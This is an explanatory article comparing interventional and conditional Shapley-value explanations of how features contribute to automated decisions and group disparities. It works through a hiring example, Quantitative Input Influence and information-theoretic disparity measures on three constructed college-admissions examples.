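# Interventional and distributional explanations of feature contributions: when each suits a model-based decision system

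## Two ways to explain what a feature contributed

Banks, courts, universities and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, bail, a place to study or a visit from a fraud investigator. The model takes recorded facts about a person, known as features, and produces a score or a yes-or-no answer. Explaining a feature's contribution means stating, usually as a number, how much of the result is due to that feature, such as how much an applicant's income raised a credit score or how much of the gap between men's and women's admission rates comes from a test.

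There are two basic ways to measure a feature's contribution. One is to change the feature and observe what the system does. The other is to study how the feature and the decisions vary together across many past cases. The two methods often disagree when features are correlated, as features of people usually are. More careful arithmetic will not remove the disagreement, because the methods measure different things.

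### The parts of a decision system

*Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) describes a decision system in which X stands for the features that go into the model. For a bank, these might be income, existing debts and years in the present job. The model's output is h(X), and the same features usually give the same output. The final decision is Ŷ (read "Y-hat"). It may simply be h(X), or a loan officer may make it after looking at h(X), the file and the applicant. In that case, two people with identical features can get different decisions.

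The fourth symbol, Z, is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender or race that decisions may not lawfully or fairly be based on. Z may or may not be one of the model's inputs. Leaving it out does not make the decisions independent of it, because the model may use a proxy, another feature that carries information about Z, as a postcode often does about race.

Dutta and colleagues separate two kinds of explanation. For an interventional explanation, the analyst changes an input's value and observes the decision, which means making up cases that never occurred. For a distributional explanation (sometimes called "observational"), the analyst needs only the joint distribution of recorded features and decisions, that is, how often each combination of feature values occurred with each decision.

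### Three levels of access

An analyst's access to the system often determines which of the two explanations is possible. An analyst who can read the model's formula or weights can trace what an input does. One who can only query the model can submit chosen inputs and see the outputs. One who has only records of past cases sees only the features and decisions that an office stored, and cannot find out what the system would have done if the form had listed a different income.

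Real audits fall at all of these levels. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into the tax administration's fraud detection for childcare allowances. The investigators had tables that counted right and wrong decisions by gender, but they had no predictor data and could not query the model. The tables showed a disparity and served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings, but nobody could have used them to divide that disparity among features. When Lum and Isaac audited the predictive-policing program PredPol in 2016, they could run the model, and they had police records and a synthetic population to run it on. They needed both the model and the data, because an analyst who can query a model but has no realistic cases to run it on does not know which inputs are worth trying.

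White-box access means, roughly, that an auditor can see the model's internals. The term "black-box access" is less clear, because it is used both for auditors who can change an input and for auditors who cannot, and that difference matters here. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) use it for an auditor who can query the system and observe its outputs, and in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) likewise describe running the model on artificial data. But Zaccour and colleagues also apply the term to an auditor who only observes a sample of inputs and outputs, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines it as having inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour.

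### The Shapley value

Both kinds of explanation commonly rely on the same rule for sharing out credit, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a contribution to game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company. Let v(S) be the profit on a day when only the employees in the set S come to work. Suppose they arrive one at a time, and credit each with the rise in profit on arrival. That rise depends on who is already there, so average it over every possible order of arrival. For employee i out of n, the average is

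φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The right-hand bracket is the rise in profit when i joins S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three employees, the weight is 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for arriving after one particular colleague and before the other, and 1/3 for arriving last.

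The shares add up to the profit with everyone present minus the profit with no one present. An employee who never changes the profit gets nothing, and two who always add the same amount get the same share. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these three properties and a fourth, technical one about adding games together.

When Shapley values are applied to a model, the features take the place of the employees. The model called h above is written f here, as is usual in the literature. For one person with feature values x, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. With nothing known, it is the average output over the population, and with everything known, it is f(x), so the Shapley values divide up the difference between this person's output and the average. They can also divide up other totals. Dutta and colleagues divide up a disparity between groups, and *Semiparametric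 Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) divides up a measure of how much the model's predictions vary.

Most models cannot run with blanks in the input, so when only the features in S are known, the analyst has to fill in values for the others.

### Two ways to fill in the blanks

The interventional Shapley value uses

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here E means an average, x_S is the person's own values for the known features, and X_rest is the remaining features, drawn without regard to x_S. In practice, the analyst picks a recorded case at random, replaces its values for the features in S with the person's, runs the model, and repeats this many times. This requires the ability to run the model, and some of the resulting inputs may be combinations of values that no real person could have.

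The conditional Shapley value uses

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Now the average covers only cases that share the known values. If the decision is simply the model's output, an analyst who has only records can compute this average without running the model, by finding the past cases that match on S and averaging their decisions. This makes it a distributional quantity.

However, matching cases soon run out. In an example from Chen and colleagues, conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet might leave only the person under study. Analysts therefore widen the match or fit a second model of how the features vary together, and errors in that model carry over into the explanation. When Lundberg and Lee introduced the software package SHAP in 2017, they defined its values with the conditional formula but approximated them with the interventional formula, which was much easier to compute. According to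 Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, default to the interventional formula. Gnasso considers the choice between the two formulas unsettled and holds that they estimate different quantities.

### One example in full

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the formulas on the model f(x1, x2) = x1, which ignores its second input. In their version the two features are always equal, but the example is more instructive if they sometimes differ. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are equal 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 people, 450 have both features at 1, 450 have both at 0, and 50 fall into each of the two mixed groups. The person whose result needs explaining has x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, so the output is 1, compared with a population average of 0.5.

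| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the row where x2 alone is known. There, the interventional formula draws x1 from the whole population, where it averages 0.5. The conditional formula draws x1 from the 500 people with x2 = 1, of whom 450 have x1 = 1, so the average is 0.9.

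With two features there are two orders, each with weight ½. The interventional values are

x1: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5
x2: ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional values are

x1: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.30
x2: ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.20

Both pairs add up to 0.5, as they must. The interventional value of 0 for x2 correctly describes the program, which would return the same output whatever the value of x2. The conditional value of 0.20 is also correct, but it reflects the information x2 provides, since learning that x2 = 1 gives someone who doesn't know x1 good reason to expect an output of 1. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the interventional values stay at 0.5 and 0, while the conditional ones become 0.70 and −0.20, because x2 = 0 suggests an output of 0 when the actual output is 1.

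Janzing and colleagues regard any credit for x2 as a mistake, because the model does not depend on it. Crediting x2 is still consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who changes nothing gets nothing, because in the conditional column x2 changes the expected output when x1 is unknown. The rule applies to the table of v(S), which no longer describes the model alone.

In this case, someone with only the records could identify the mechanism if nothing unrecorded affects the decision, because the decision follows x1 in all 100 mixed records. If the features always agreed, there would be no mixed records, and f = x1 and f = x2 would produce identical data. The conditional values would then be 0.25 each.

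If the two features agree only half the time, they are independent, so knowing x2 doesn't help predict x1 and the 0.9 in the table drops to 0.5. The two columns are then identical, and both methods give Shapley values of 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. The methods agree for any model with independent features, because drawing the missing features from people who share the known values is then the same as drawing them from everybody. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation with f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3, independent features that average zero, and a case in which all three equal 1. Both methods gave 1, 2 and 3. When the features were correlated, the conditional method spread the credit among them.

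### Measuring a disparity in bits

A question about discrimination concerns a pattern across many people, so it needs a measure of how strongly decisions depend on the protected attribute. Dutta and colleagues use mutual information,

I(Z;Ŷ) = Σ p(z,y) log₂ [ p(z,y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of attribute and decision. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent. The result counts how many bits of information one variable gives about the other, a bit being what one learns from the answer to a fair yes-or-no question.

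Suppose half the applicants are women and half are men. If every man gets a loan and no woman does, an applicant's gender can be inferred with certainty from the decision, so the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. If a fair coin toss decides each loan, the mutual information is 0. An intermediate case is the sum of gender, coded as 0 or 1, and a fair coin toss, also coded as 0 or 1. Gender can be inferred with certainty from a total of 0 or 2, but a total of 1 is equally likely for men and women. Half the totals are 1, so the total carries half a bit of information about gender on average.

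Now let x2 in the worked example be gender. The decision matches x2 in 90% of cases, so their mutual information is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. The interventional value of x2 is exactly zero, but there is still a sizeable gender disparity in the decisions because x1 is a proxy for x2. Mutual information has no sign, so a system that favoured women as strongly as this one favours men would have the same score.

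### Two meanings of "interventional"

So far, intervening has meant entering a different number into the model. Janzing and colleagues make this explicit by distinguishing a person's true features from the copies entered into the computer. Changing one copy doesn't change the others, even if the true features affect one another. They can therefore sample the remaining inputs independently of the known ones and still call the result causal, because it describes causes and effects inside the program.

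Other authors use "intervention" to mean a change to the feature itself. The online text *Shapley Explanations* illustrates the difference with a loan applicant, who might ask what would happen if they resubmitted the form with a higher income, or if they actually earned more. The two answers can differ if the applicant saves a fixed share of income and the model also takes savings as an input.

Answering the question about actually earning more requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which, and records alone generally do not supply one. In the worked example, the 1,000 records look the same whether x2 causes x1, x1 causes x2, or a third factor causes both. If x2 causes x1, changing x2 to 1 in the world makes x1 equal to 1 in 90% of cases, and x2's share of the credit is 0.20. Otherwise, changing x2 does not affect x1, and x2's share is 0.

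Papers use "interventional" in both senses, but the model-input sense is more common. Dutta and colleagues use it, as do Chen, Janizek and colleagues. More recent examples are *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) and Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, uses the word to mean a change in the world, as does *cc-Shapley* (2026), which computes its interventional quantities from a causal model of the features. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, use the word in both senses and treat the model-input version as a special case.

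The notation is ambiguous too. Causal researchers write do(X = x) for setting a variable rather than observing it, but *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses the same symbol for simply changing a model's input. Some authors therefore use a word other than "interventional". In their survey of algorithms, Chen and colleagues call the model-input version "marginal" to avoid the ambiguity. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) follow a change in one feature through a causal graph to the others. They chose the name "causal" because "interventional" was already in use.

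## A moving company's hiring system: does it use gender or lifting ability?

A moving company uses a model to help decide whom to hire. The model takes each applicant's age, gender, marital status, education and ability to lift heavy weights as inputs. On average, men can lift more than women, and the company hires men more often. The model could be using gender, lifting ability or both. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, use this example to argue that an analyst has to intervene to find out which of these the model uses.

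In the example, the model approves 20% of women. An analyst replaces the gender entry on every woman's application with a random value and reruns the model, and the number of approved women does not change. When the analyst does the same with lifting ability, women's hiring goes up by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences women's approval more than gender does.

Whether the system uses gender or lifting ability matters legally. According to the summary of US law in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022), disparate treatment means that a decision depends on the protected attribute even among people who are otherwise alike. Disparate impact means that outcomes differ between groups, and an employer can defend it by showing business necessity. A moving company could plausibly offer that defence for selecting on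 lifting ability, but not for selecting on gender.

Suppose half the applicants are women, 20% of the women and 60% of the men can lift the required weight, and the model hires exactly the applicants who can. Across all applicants, 40% can lift it, so a woman whose lifting ability is drawn at random from all applicants has a 40% chance of being hired instead of 20%.

### Quantitative Input Influence

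Datta and colleagues call their measure Quantitative Input Influence (QII). The analyst first chooses a quantity of interest, Q, which is a number that describes the system's behaviour, such as the share of women it hires. Next, the analyst replaces one input, i, with a value drawn at random from that input's recorded values, independently of everything else about the applicant. The other inputs keep their values, so they stay correlated with one another but not with i. The influence of i is the difference between the two results:

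ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Here X stands for the real inputs and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same inputs with input i redrawn. If Q is the share of women hired, lifting ability has an influence of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 and gender has an influence of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The minus sign means the model's use of lifting ability lowers the share of women hired. For men, the influence of lifting ability is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2.

Q can also be the decision about one person. Averaging that version over everyone gives the probability that redrawing an input changes a person's decision. All versions require the ability to run the model.

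Changing one input at a time can miss an influence. Datta and colleagues describe a model that approves only people who are both old and rich. The model still refuses a young, poor person if only their age or only their income changes, although both inputs matter. This problem was common in a test on census data, where more than half of 19,537 people had no input with any influence on its own. Datta and colleagues therefore also redraw several inputs together and use the Shapley value to divide the combined effect. The result is a kind of interventional Shapley value.

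They apply this version to Mr Z, a Black man born in 1984 with no history of drug use or smoking. A model trained on survey data nevertheless classified him as likely to have been arrested. His race, birth year and gender influenced the result most. Redrawing race breaks its correlation with the other inputs, so the model must have been using race itself.

### Models trained with and without gender

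Datta and colleagues also compared QII with measures of association. They used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and a survey of young Americans born between 1980 and 1984 to predict whether someone had ever been arrested. For the experiment, they trained four types of model on each dataset, once with gender as an input and once without it.

The table gives the mutual information between gender and the model's output, and the average influence of gender.

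| Model and data | Mutual information, gender included | Mutual information, gender left out | Influence, gender included | Influence, gender left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, income | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, arrests | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Support vector machine, income | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Support vector machine, arrests | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0 |
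| Decision tree, income | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Decision tree, arrests | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Random forest, income | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Random forest, arrests | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.109 | 0 |

In the first row, an influence of 0.036 means that redrawing gender changes the model's output for 3.6% of people. Without gender as an input, the influence is exactly 0, but mutual information falls only from 0.045 to 0.043. For the support vector machine trained on arrests, mutual information rises from 0.047 to 0.053 without gender as an input.

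The main finding is that mutual information barely differs between a model that has gender as an input and one that doesn't. The zeros were guaranteed, because an input that a model never receives cannot influence it. However, an analyst with only records can do better than measure the overall association. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a method called CONDOR, which removes the part of a ranking and of the protected attribute that the other recorded features can account for, then tests whether the remainders are still associated. At the moving company, this means comparing men and women with the same lifting ability. The method requires records of the relevant features and enough men and women who are similar in those features.

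Mutual information stays so high because other features carry much of the same information. In the census data, being a husband is one of the two attributes most correlated with sex, according to Grabowicz and colleagues.

Grabowicz and colleagues also show how a model shifts its weight onto such features. In their example, a biased lender sets interest rates by the formula y = β₀ − x₁ − z, where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's salary and z encodes race, with higher values for white applicants. A third feature, x₂, encodes the wealth of the applicant's postcode area. It plays no part in the lender's formula but has a correlation of r with race. If a developer leaves out race and fits a linear model to the lender's past decisions, the result is

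ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

Race now has zero influence, and the postcode, which the lender never used, has a weight of r. If all three variables have a variance of 1 and salary is uncorrelated with the other two, the covariance between race and the interest rate falls to r² times its original value, which is 81% when r = 0.9.

Their remedy is itself an intervention. The developer trains the model with race included, then averages its predictions for each applicant over random draws of race. In the lending example, the result is β₀ − x₁ minus the average of z, so race has no influence and the postcode does not act as a proxy for it.

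### The case for giving an unused input zero

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the entries in the computer, and explain why an analyst should redraw an input instead of conditioning on it. Learning that an applicant to the moving company is a woman lowers the chance that she can lift the weight from 40% to 20%, and her expected chance of being hired drops equally. Her hiring chance drops only because of lifting ability. If the analyst instead types "female" into the gender field of randomly chosen applications, the lifting entries don't change, so the hiring rate stays at 40%. In causal notation, E[Ŷ | gender = female] is 0.2 and E[Ŷ | do(gender = female)] is 0.4.

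For a woman who cannot lift the weight, the output is 0, which is 0.4 below the average. The interventional Shapley values are 0 for gender and −0.4 for lifting ability. The conditional Shapley values are −0.1 for gender and −0.3 for lifting ability.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that the conditional figures depend on an unjustified causal assumption. With two features, each figure is the average of the feature's values under two causal accounts, both of which credit the cause before its effect. If gender affects lifting ability, each feature gets −0.2. If lifting ability affects gender, gender gets 0 and lifting ability gets −0.4. The averages, −0.1 for gender and −0.3 for lifting ability, equal the conditional values, even though the second account is absurd. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional method treats correlation as causation.

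That criticism applies to someone who takes −0.1 as the effect of gender, but not to someone who uses it to measure how well gender predicts the decision. And the more plausible of the two accounts gives gender −0.2, which is further from zero than the conditional value. The case for giving gender zero therefore depends on what the program does with its entries, not on what causes what among people.

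Janzing and colleagues also ran 1,000 trials with linear models, comparing both kinds of Shapley value with what they considered the correct contribution, the feature's coefficient times the distance of its value from the average. The interventional values came closer. But as *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) points out, only interventional Shapley values equal that product for a linear model. The experiment therefore measured how well each method reproduced the interventional answer, and it cannot show that this answer is right.

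Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue instead from Shapley's principle that a player who changes nothing gets no credit. Their Dummy axiom applies this principle to the model itself, so a feature the model ignores must get zero credit.

They show that conditional Shapley values can violate this badly. In one example, the output is y², and a second feature, x, is not used. In almost all cases, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the average output is about 2.5. In one very rare case, both features are 5 and the output is 25. Either value alone identifies the rare case, so the conditional method divides the difference of 22.5 from the average equally between the two features and gives the unused one 11.25.

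The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three. Conditional values still gave credit to the other seven. Adding a little noise made every patient's measurements unique, and all ten features then got identical credit. They warn that a fairness auditor could wrongly conclude from such values that a model is sensitive to a feature it ignores. At the moving company, a gender value of −0.1 could mislead an auditor in the same way.

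### Proxies remain

The finding that gender has zero influence rules out one explanation of the hiring gap, that the system uses gender itself, but the company still hires 60% of men and 20% of women.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a dispute over whether to credit a feature that has no effect when changed. Merrick and Taly consider this paradoxical. Adler and colleagues want to count a feature's indirect influence because it can expose a model that relies on a proxy.

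Conditional values reflect indirect influence, but Kumar and colleagues show that the amount depends on which features the auditor lists. Suppose the moving company's form also has a title field, "Mr" or "Ms", that always agrees with gender. For the woman who cannot lift the weight, gender's conditional value then shrinks from −0.10 to about −0.07, and title also gets about −0.07. Their total, −0.13, is larger in magnitude than gender's original value, although the decisions have not changed. Two auditors of the same system could therefore report different figures for gender if only one of them lists title.

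Another approach is to look for proxies directly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a single feature, such as the name on a résumé, can reveal gender, as can a combination of features, such as a browsing history. Sharma (2026), who works at the lending company Upstart, proposes a test in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that flags a feature if any of its values, or any range of values, makes it sufficiently likely that a person belongs to a protected group. In the moving company example, learning that an applicant can lift the weight triples the odds that the applicant is a man, from 1:1 to 3:1. But the test uses only the feature and the group, so it would give the same result if the model ignored lifting ability.

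### Influence on group disparity

To find out which proxies actually produce a gap, Datta and colleagues make the gap itself the quantity of interest:

Q = | P(hired | woman) − P(hired | man) |

Q is now the difference between the two groups' hiring rates. It isn't their ratio, which US employment guidelines compare with a threshold of 80%, because the ratio becomes unstable when few people are hired. An input's influence is again Q with the real inputs minus Q after that input is redrawn. At the moving company, the real difference is 0.4. Redrawing lifting ability gives both groups a 40% hiring rate, so its influence is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. Redrawing gender leaves the difference at 0.4, so its influence is 0.

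By this formula, an input's influence is positive if the model's use of it widens the gap and negative if it narrows the gap. The paper reverses these signs when discussing its results. It describes most inputs to an income model as having negative influence on the gap between the sexes, but then states that redrawing them would make the gap smaller, which by the formula means their influence is positive.

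In the income model, redrawing marital status changes the gap between the sexes by 0.09, compared with 0.07 for sex itself. In the arrest model, redrawing drug history changes the gap between racial groups by 0.08, compared with only 0.01 for race. The charts and the formula may use opposite signs, so the direction of these effects is uncertain, but their sizes are unaffected. Some redraws produce impossible inputs, such as a husband who has never married.

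The effects of different inputs can also cancel out. One feature might raise the hiring rate for men and another the rate for women, leaving the two rates equal. Redrawing either feature would then create a gap, so both would have negative influence even though there was no gap to explain. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes checking for such cases by using a second model to predict each person's protected attribute from the Shapley values of their features. If the predictions are better than chance, the check counts the groups as unequally treated.

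This check would flag the moving company too. Lifting ability gets an interventional Shapley value of +0.6 for applicants who can lift the weight and −0.4 for those who cannot. Guessing "man" for the first group and "woman" for the second would be right 70% of the time. A company that needs strong workers would object that this isn't evidence of discrimination.

QII can measure how much a model relies on an input, but Datta and colleagues do not use it to settle disputes over whether the model should rely on that input. They mention the SAT, an American admissions test. Most people accept it as a basis for admission, but its scores may be a proxy for several protected attributes, and several universities have stopped requiring them for that reason. Datta and colleagues also leave it to policymakers to decide whether a company discriminates if its model receives gender as an input but does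 not use it.

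## Three college admissions examples where the two explanations agree and disagree

At the moving company, an influence of zero for gender correctly describes the program, but the company cannot learn from it how changing the model would affect the hiring gap. Dutta and colleagues study this problem with three constructed examples in which a college decides on applicants from two features. A reader can check every number by hand.

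All three examples use the same two variables. Z is gender, coded here as 1 for men and 0 for women. U is ability, coded as 1 for high and 0 for low. Each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two are independent, so high ability is equally common among men and women.

### Redundant and unique information

With records alone, an analyst can ask how much of the information about gender in the decisions is also present in a given feature. A correlation cannot answer this, because it relates two quantities and the question involves three: gender, the decision and the feature. Dutta and colleagues therefore use partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two sources, A and B, jointly carry about Z into four parts, none of them negative:

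I(Z;(A,B)) = redundant part + part unique to A + part unique to B + synergistic part

Redundant information about Z, Red(Z:(A,B)), is present in both A and B. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) gives the example of a zip code and a county, which may carry the same information about race. Unique information, Uni(Z:A|B), is present in A but not in B, as when someone's shopping preferences carry information about gender that their address does not. Synergistic information, Syn(Z:(A,B)), is available only from A and B together. If B is a coin toss and A records whether Z matches it, neither alone helps anyone guess Z, but together they determine it.

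The four parts are linked to ordinary mutual information by two identities:

I(Z;A) = Uni(Z:A|B) + Red(Z:(A,B))
I(Z;A|B) = Uni(Z:A|B) + Syn(Z:(A,B))

The quantity I(Z;A|B) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that A adds about Z for someone who already knows B. The identities do not determine the four parts, but once one part has a definition, the other three follow. Dutta and colleagues use a definition of unique information that Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014:

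Uni(Z:A|B) = min I_Q(Z;A|B), over all Q in Δ_p

Here Q is a joint distribution of Z, A and B, and Δ_p contains every Q that agrees with the real data on two tables: how often each value of Z occurs with each value of A, and how often each value of Z occurs with each value of B. How A and B vary together is otherwise free. The idea is that if A has information about Z that B lacks, there should be some task in which A predicts Z better than B does, and whether such a task exists depends only on the two tables. Every Q in Δ_p therefore has the same unique information. Some also have synergy, which raises I_Q(Z;A|B), so taking the minimum removes the synergy.

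In the matching example, three unrelated coin tosses would produce the same two tables. A would then add no information about Z, so the minimum is 0. In the real data, A adds 1 bit about Z once B is known, and all of it is synergy.

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the many alternatives to this definition, and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) reports further inconsistencies in the framework. The choice of definition could change the results on real data, but it does not change them in the three admissions examples, because the two identities and the rule against negative parts determine every value.

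### Two measures of contribution

Dutta and colleagues propose two measures that use the Shapley value to divide the disparity I(Z;Ŷ) among the features, again giving each order of adding them equal weight. The measures differ in v(S), the amount credited to a set of features S.

The interventional contribution uses v(S) = I(Z;Ŷ(S)). To compute this, the analyst runs the model on every applicant with each feature outside S fixed at a constant, such as its average, and measures the disparity in the outputs.

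The potential contribution uses v(S) = Red(Z:(Ŷ,X_S)), the information about gender found in both the decisions and the features in S. An analyst can compute it from records. Dutta and colleagues call it "potential" because an analyst who cannot intervene has no way to check whether changing the feature would change the disparity.

Unlike an interventional contribution, a potential contribution can never be negative, because adding a feature to S never reduces the redundant information. It also cannot exceed the total disparity. The potential contributions add up to that total if the recorded features fully determine the decision, but they can fall short if a person also weighs unrecorded factors.

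The computation needed for both measures grows quickly with the number of features, since 20 features form more than a million possible sets. For potential contributions, Dutta and colleagues suggest skipping some of these sets. Once the redundant information for one set is close to the total disparity, larger sets that contain it can add almost nothing.

### Two identical scores

In the first example, each applicant has scores from two courses, which are always equal: X1 = X2 = Z + U. A man of high ability scores 2 in both, while a woman of high ability scores 1. The college uses only the first score, so Ŷ = X1. Ŷ is again the sum of gender and a fair coin toss, so the disparity is ½ bit.

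| Features in S | Interventional v(S) | Distributional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X1 only | ½ | ½ |
| X2 only | 0 | ½ |
| both | ½ | ½ |

In the interventional column, holding X1 constant gives every applicant the same output, so X2 alone produces no disparity. In the distributional column, the decision gives no further information about gender once X1 is known, so I(Z;Ŷ|X1) = 0. Unique information cannot exceed this quantity, so it is also 0, and the whole ½ bit is redundant. X2 has the same values as X1 in the records, so its distributional figure is the same.

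The interventional contributions are

X1: ½(½ − 0) + ½(½ − 0) = ½
X2: ½(0 − 0) + ½(½ − ½) = 0

and the potential contributions are

X1: ½(½ − 0) + ½(½ − ½) = ¼
X2: ½(½ − 0) + ½(½ − ½) = ¼

The interventional figures describe the mechanism correctly, but Dutta and colleagues point out that an admissions committee could draw the wrong conclusion from them. Seeing that all of the disparity comes from the first course, the committee might drop that score and retrain the model on the second. A model trained to reproduce the college's past decisions would then learn Ŷ = X2. Every applicant would get the same result as before, and the disparity would still be ½ bit.

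The committee mistakenly treats a statement about the present model as a forecast about the retrained one. X2 has a contribution of 0 because the present model ignores it, but the retrained model will no longer ignore it.

The potential contributions also do not predict the effect of dropping a score. X1's potential contribution is ¼ bit, but dropping X1 alone would remove nothing, and dropping both scores would remove the full ½ bit. The table is a better guide than the shares because its distributional entry for X2 alone is ½, which means the second score carries all the information about gender that the decisions contain.

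### A neutral score that adds to the disparity

In the second example, the first score is still X1 = Z + U, but the second measures ability alone, so X2 = U. The college subtracts the second score from the first, so Ŷ = X1 − X2 = Z. The decision equals the applicant's gender, and the disparity is 1 bit.

| Features in S | Interventional v(S) | Distributional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X1 only | ½ | ½ |
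| X2 only | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, holding X2 constant leaves X1 minus a fixed number, which carries ½ bit of information about gender. Holding X1 constant leaves a fixed number minus ability, which carries no information about gender.

For the distributional column, the decision always equals gender, so the information it adds to a set of features equals the uncertainty about gender that those features leave. X1 leaves ½ bit of uncertainty, so ½ bit of the decision's information is unique and the other ½ bit is redundant. X2 leaves the full bit, so nothing is redundant. The two scores together leave no uncertainty, so the whole bit is redundant.

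The two columns are identical, so both measures give

X1: ½(½ − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ¾
X2: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − ½) = ¼

Dutta and colleagues call this disparity amplification. An auditor who checked each feature separately for an association with gender would clear X2, since ability is equally common among men and women. But X1 alone could produce only ½ bit of disparity. Subtracting X2 removes ability from X1 and leaves only gender. Both measures assign X2 a contribution to the disparity, and the distributional one can be computed without access to the model.

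The exact agreement depends on how the analyst removes a feature. If the analyst redraws X2 at random, as in Datta and colleagues' method, instead of holding it constant, the output is gender plus the difference between two unrelated ability values. The output's information about gender then falls from ½ bit to about 0.31 bits, and the interventional contributions become about 0.66 and 0.34 bits. These still add up to 1 bit but no longer match the potential contributions.

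### A disparity that cancels out

In the third example, the model receives gender itself as one input and ability as the other, so X1 = Z and X2 = U. The decision is Ŷ = Z XOR U, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1 and 0 otherwise. If there are 400 applicants, with 100 in each combination of gender and ability, the college admits the 100 high-ability women and the 100 low-ability men and rejects everyone else.

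Half of the women and half of the men get in, so the decision is statistically independent of gender and I(Z;Ŷ) = 0. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender entry had been different. Dutta and colleagues call this masked discrimination.

| Features in S | Interventional v(S) | Distributional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X1 only | 1 | 0 |
| X2 only | 0 | 0 |
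| both | 0 | 0 |

The output equals gender if the analyst holds ability at 0 and the reverse of gender if the analyst holds it at 1. Either way, the output carries 1 bit of information about gender. The distributional column is 0 throughout because redundant information is part of I(Z;Ŷ), which is 0.

The interventional contributions are

X1: ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = ½
X2: ½(0 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = −½

while both potential contributions are 0. The negative figure means that using ability hides the disparity that using gender creates. The two contributions cancel, as they must when the total is 0.

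Intervention's apparent advantage here also depends on the constant. If the analyst redraws ability at random instead, the output is gender XOR an unrelated coin toss, so it is independent of gender. Every entry in the interventional column is then 0, and so are both contributions. The analyst also can't use average ability as the constant, because it is ½ and XOR is defined only for 0 and 1.

A simpler test, if the analyst can run the model, is to change one applicant's gender entry and see whether the decision changes. Here it always does. Datta and colleagues' average over individual decisions would also reveal the problem. Redrawing gender changes the entry half the time, and each change reverses the decision, so gender's influence would be ½.

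### Comparing applicants with the same ability

Someone with only the records can find this discrimination too. Among applicants of high ability, the college admits every woman and no man, and among those of low ability it does the reverse. Once ability is known, the decision reveals gender completely, so I(Z;Ŷ|X2), which is also a distributional quantity, is 1 bit. The potential contributions are zero because they divide up I(Z;Ŷ) and leave out synergy, which accounts for the whole bit.

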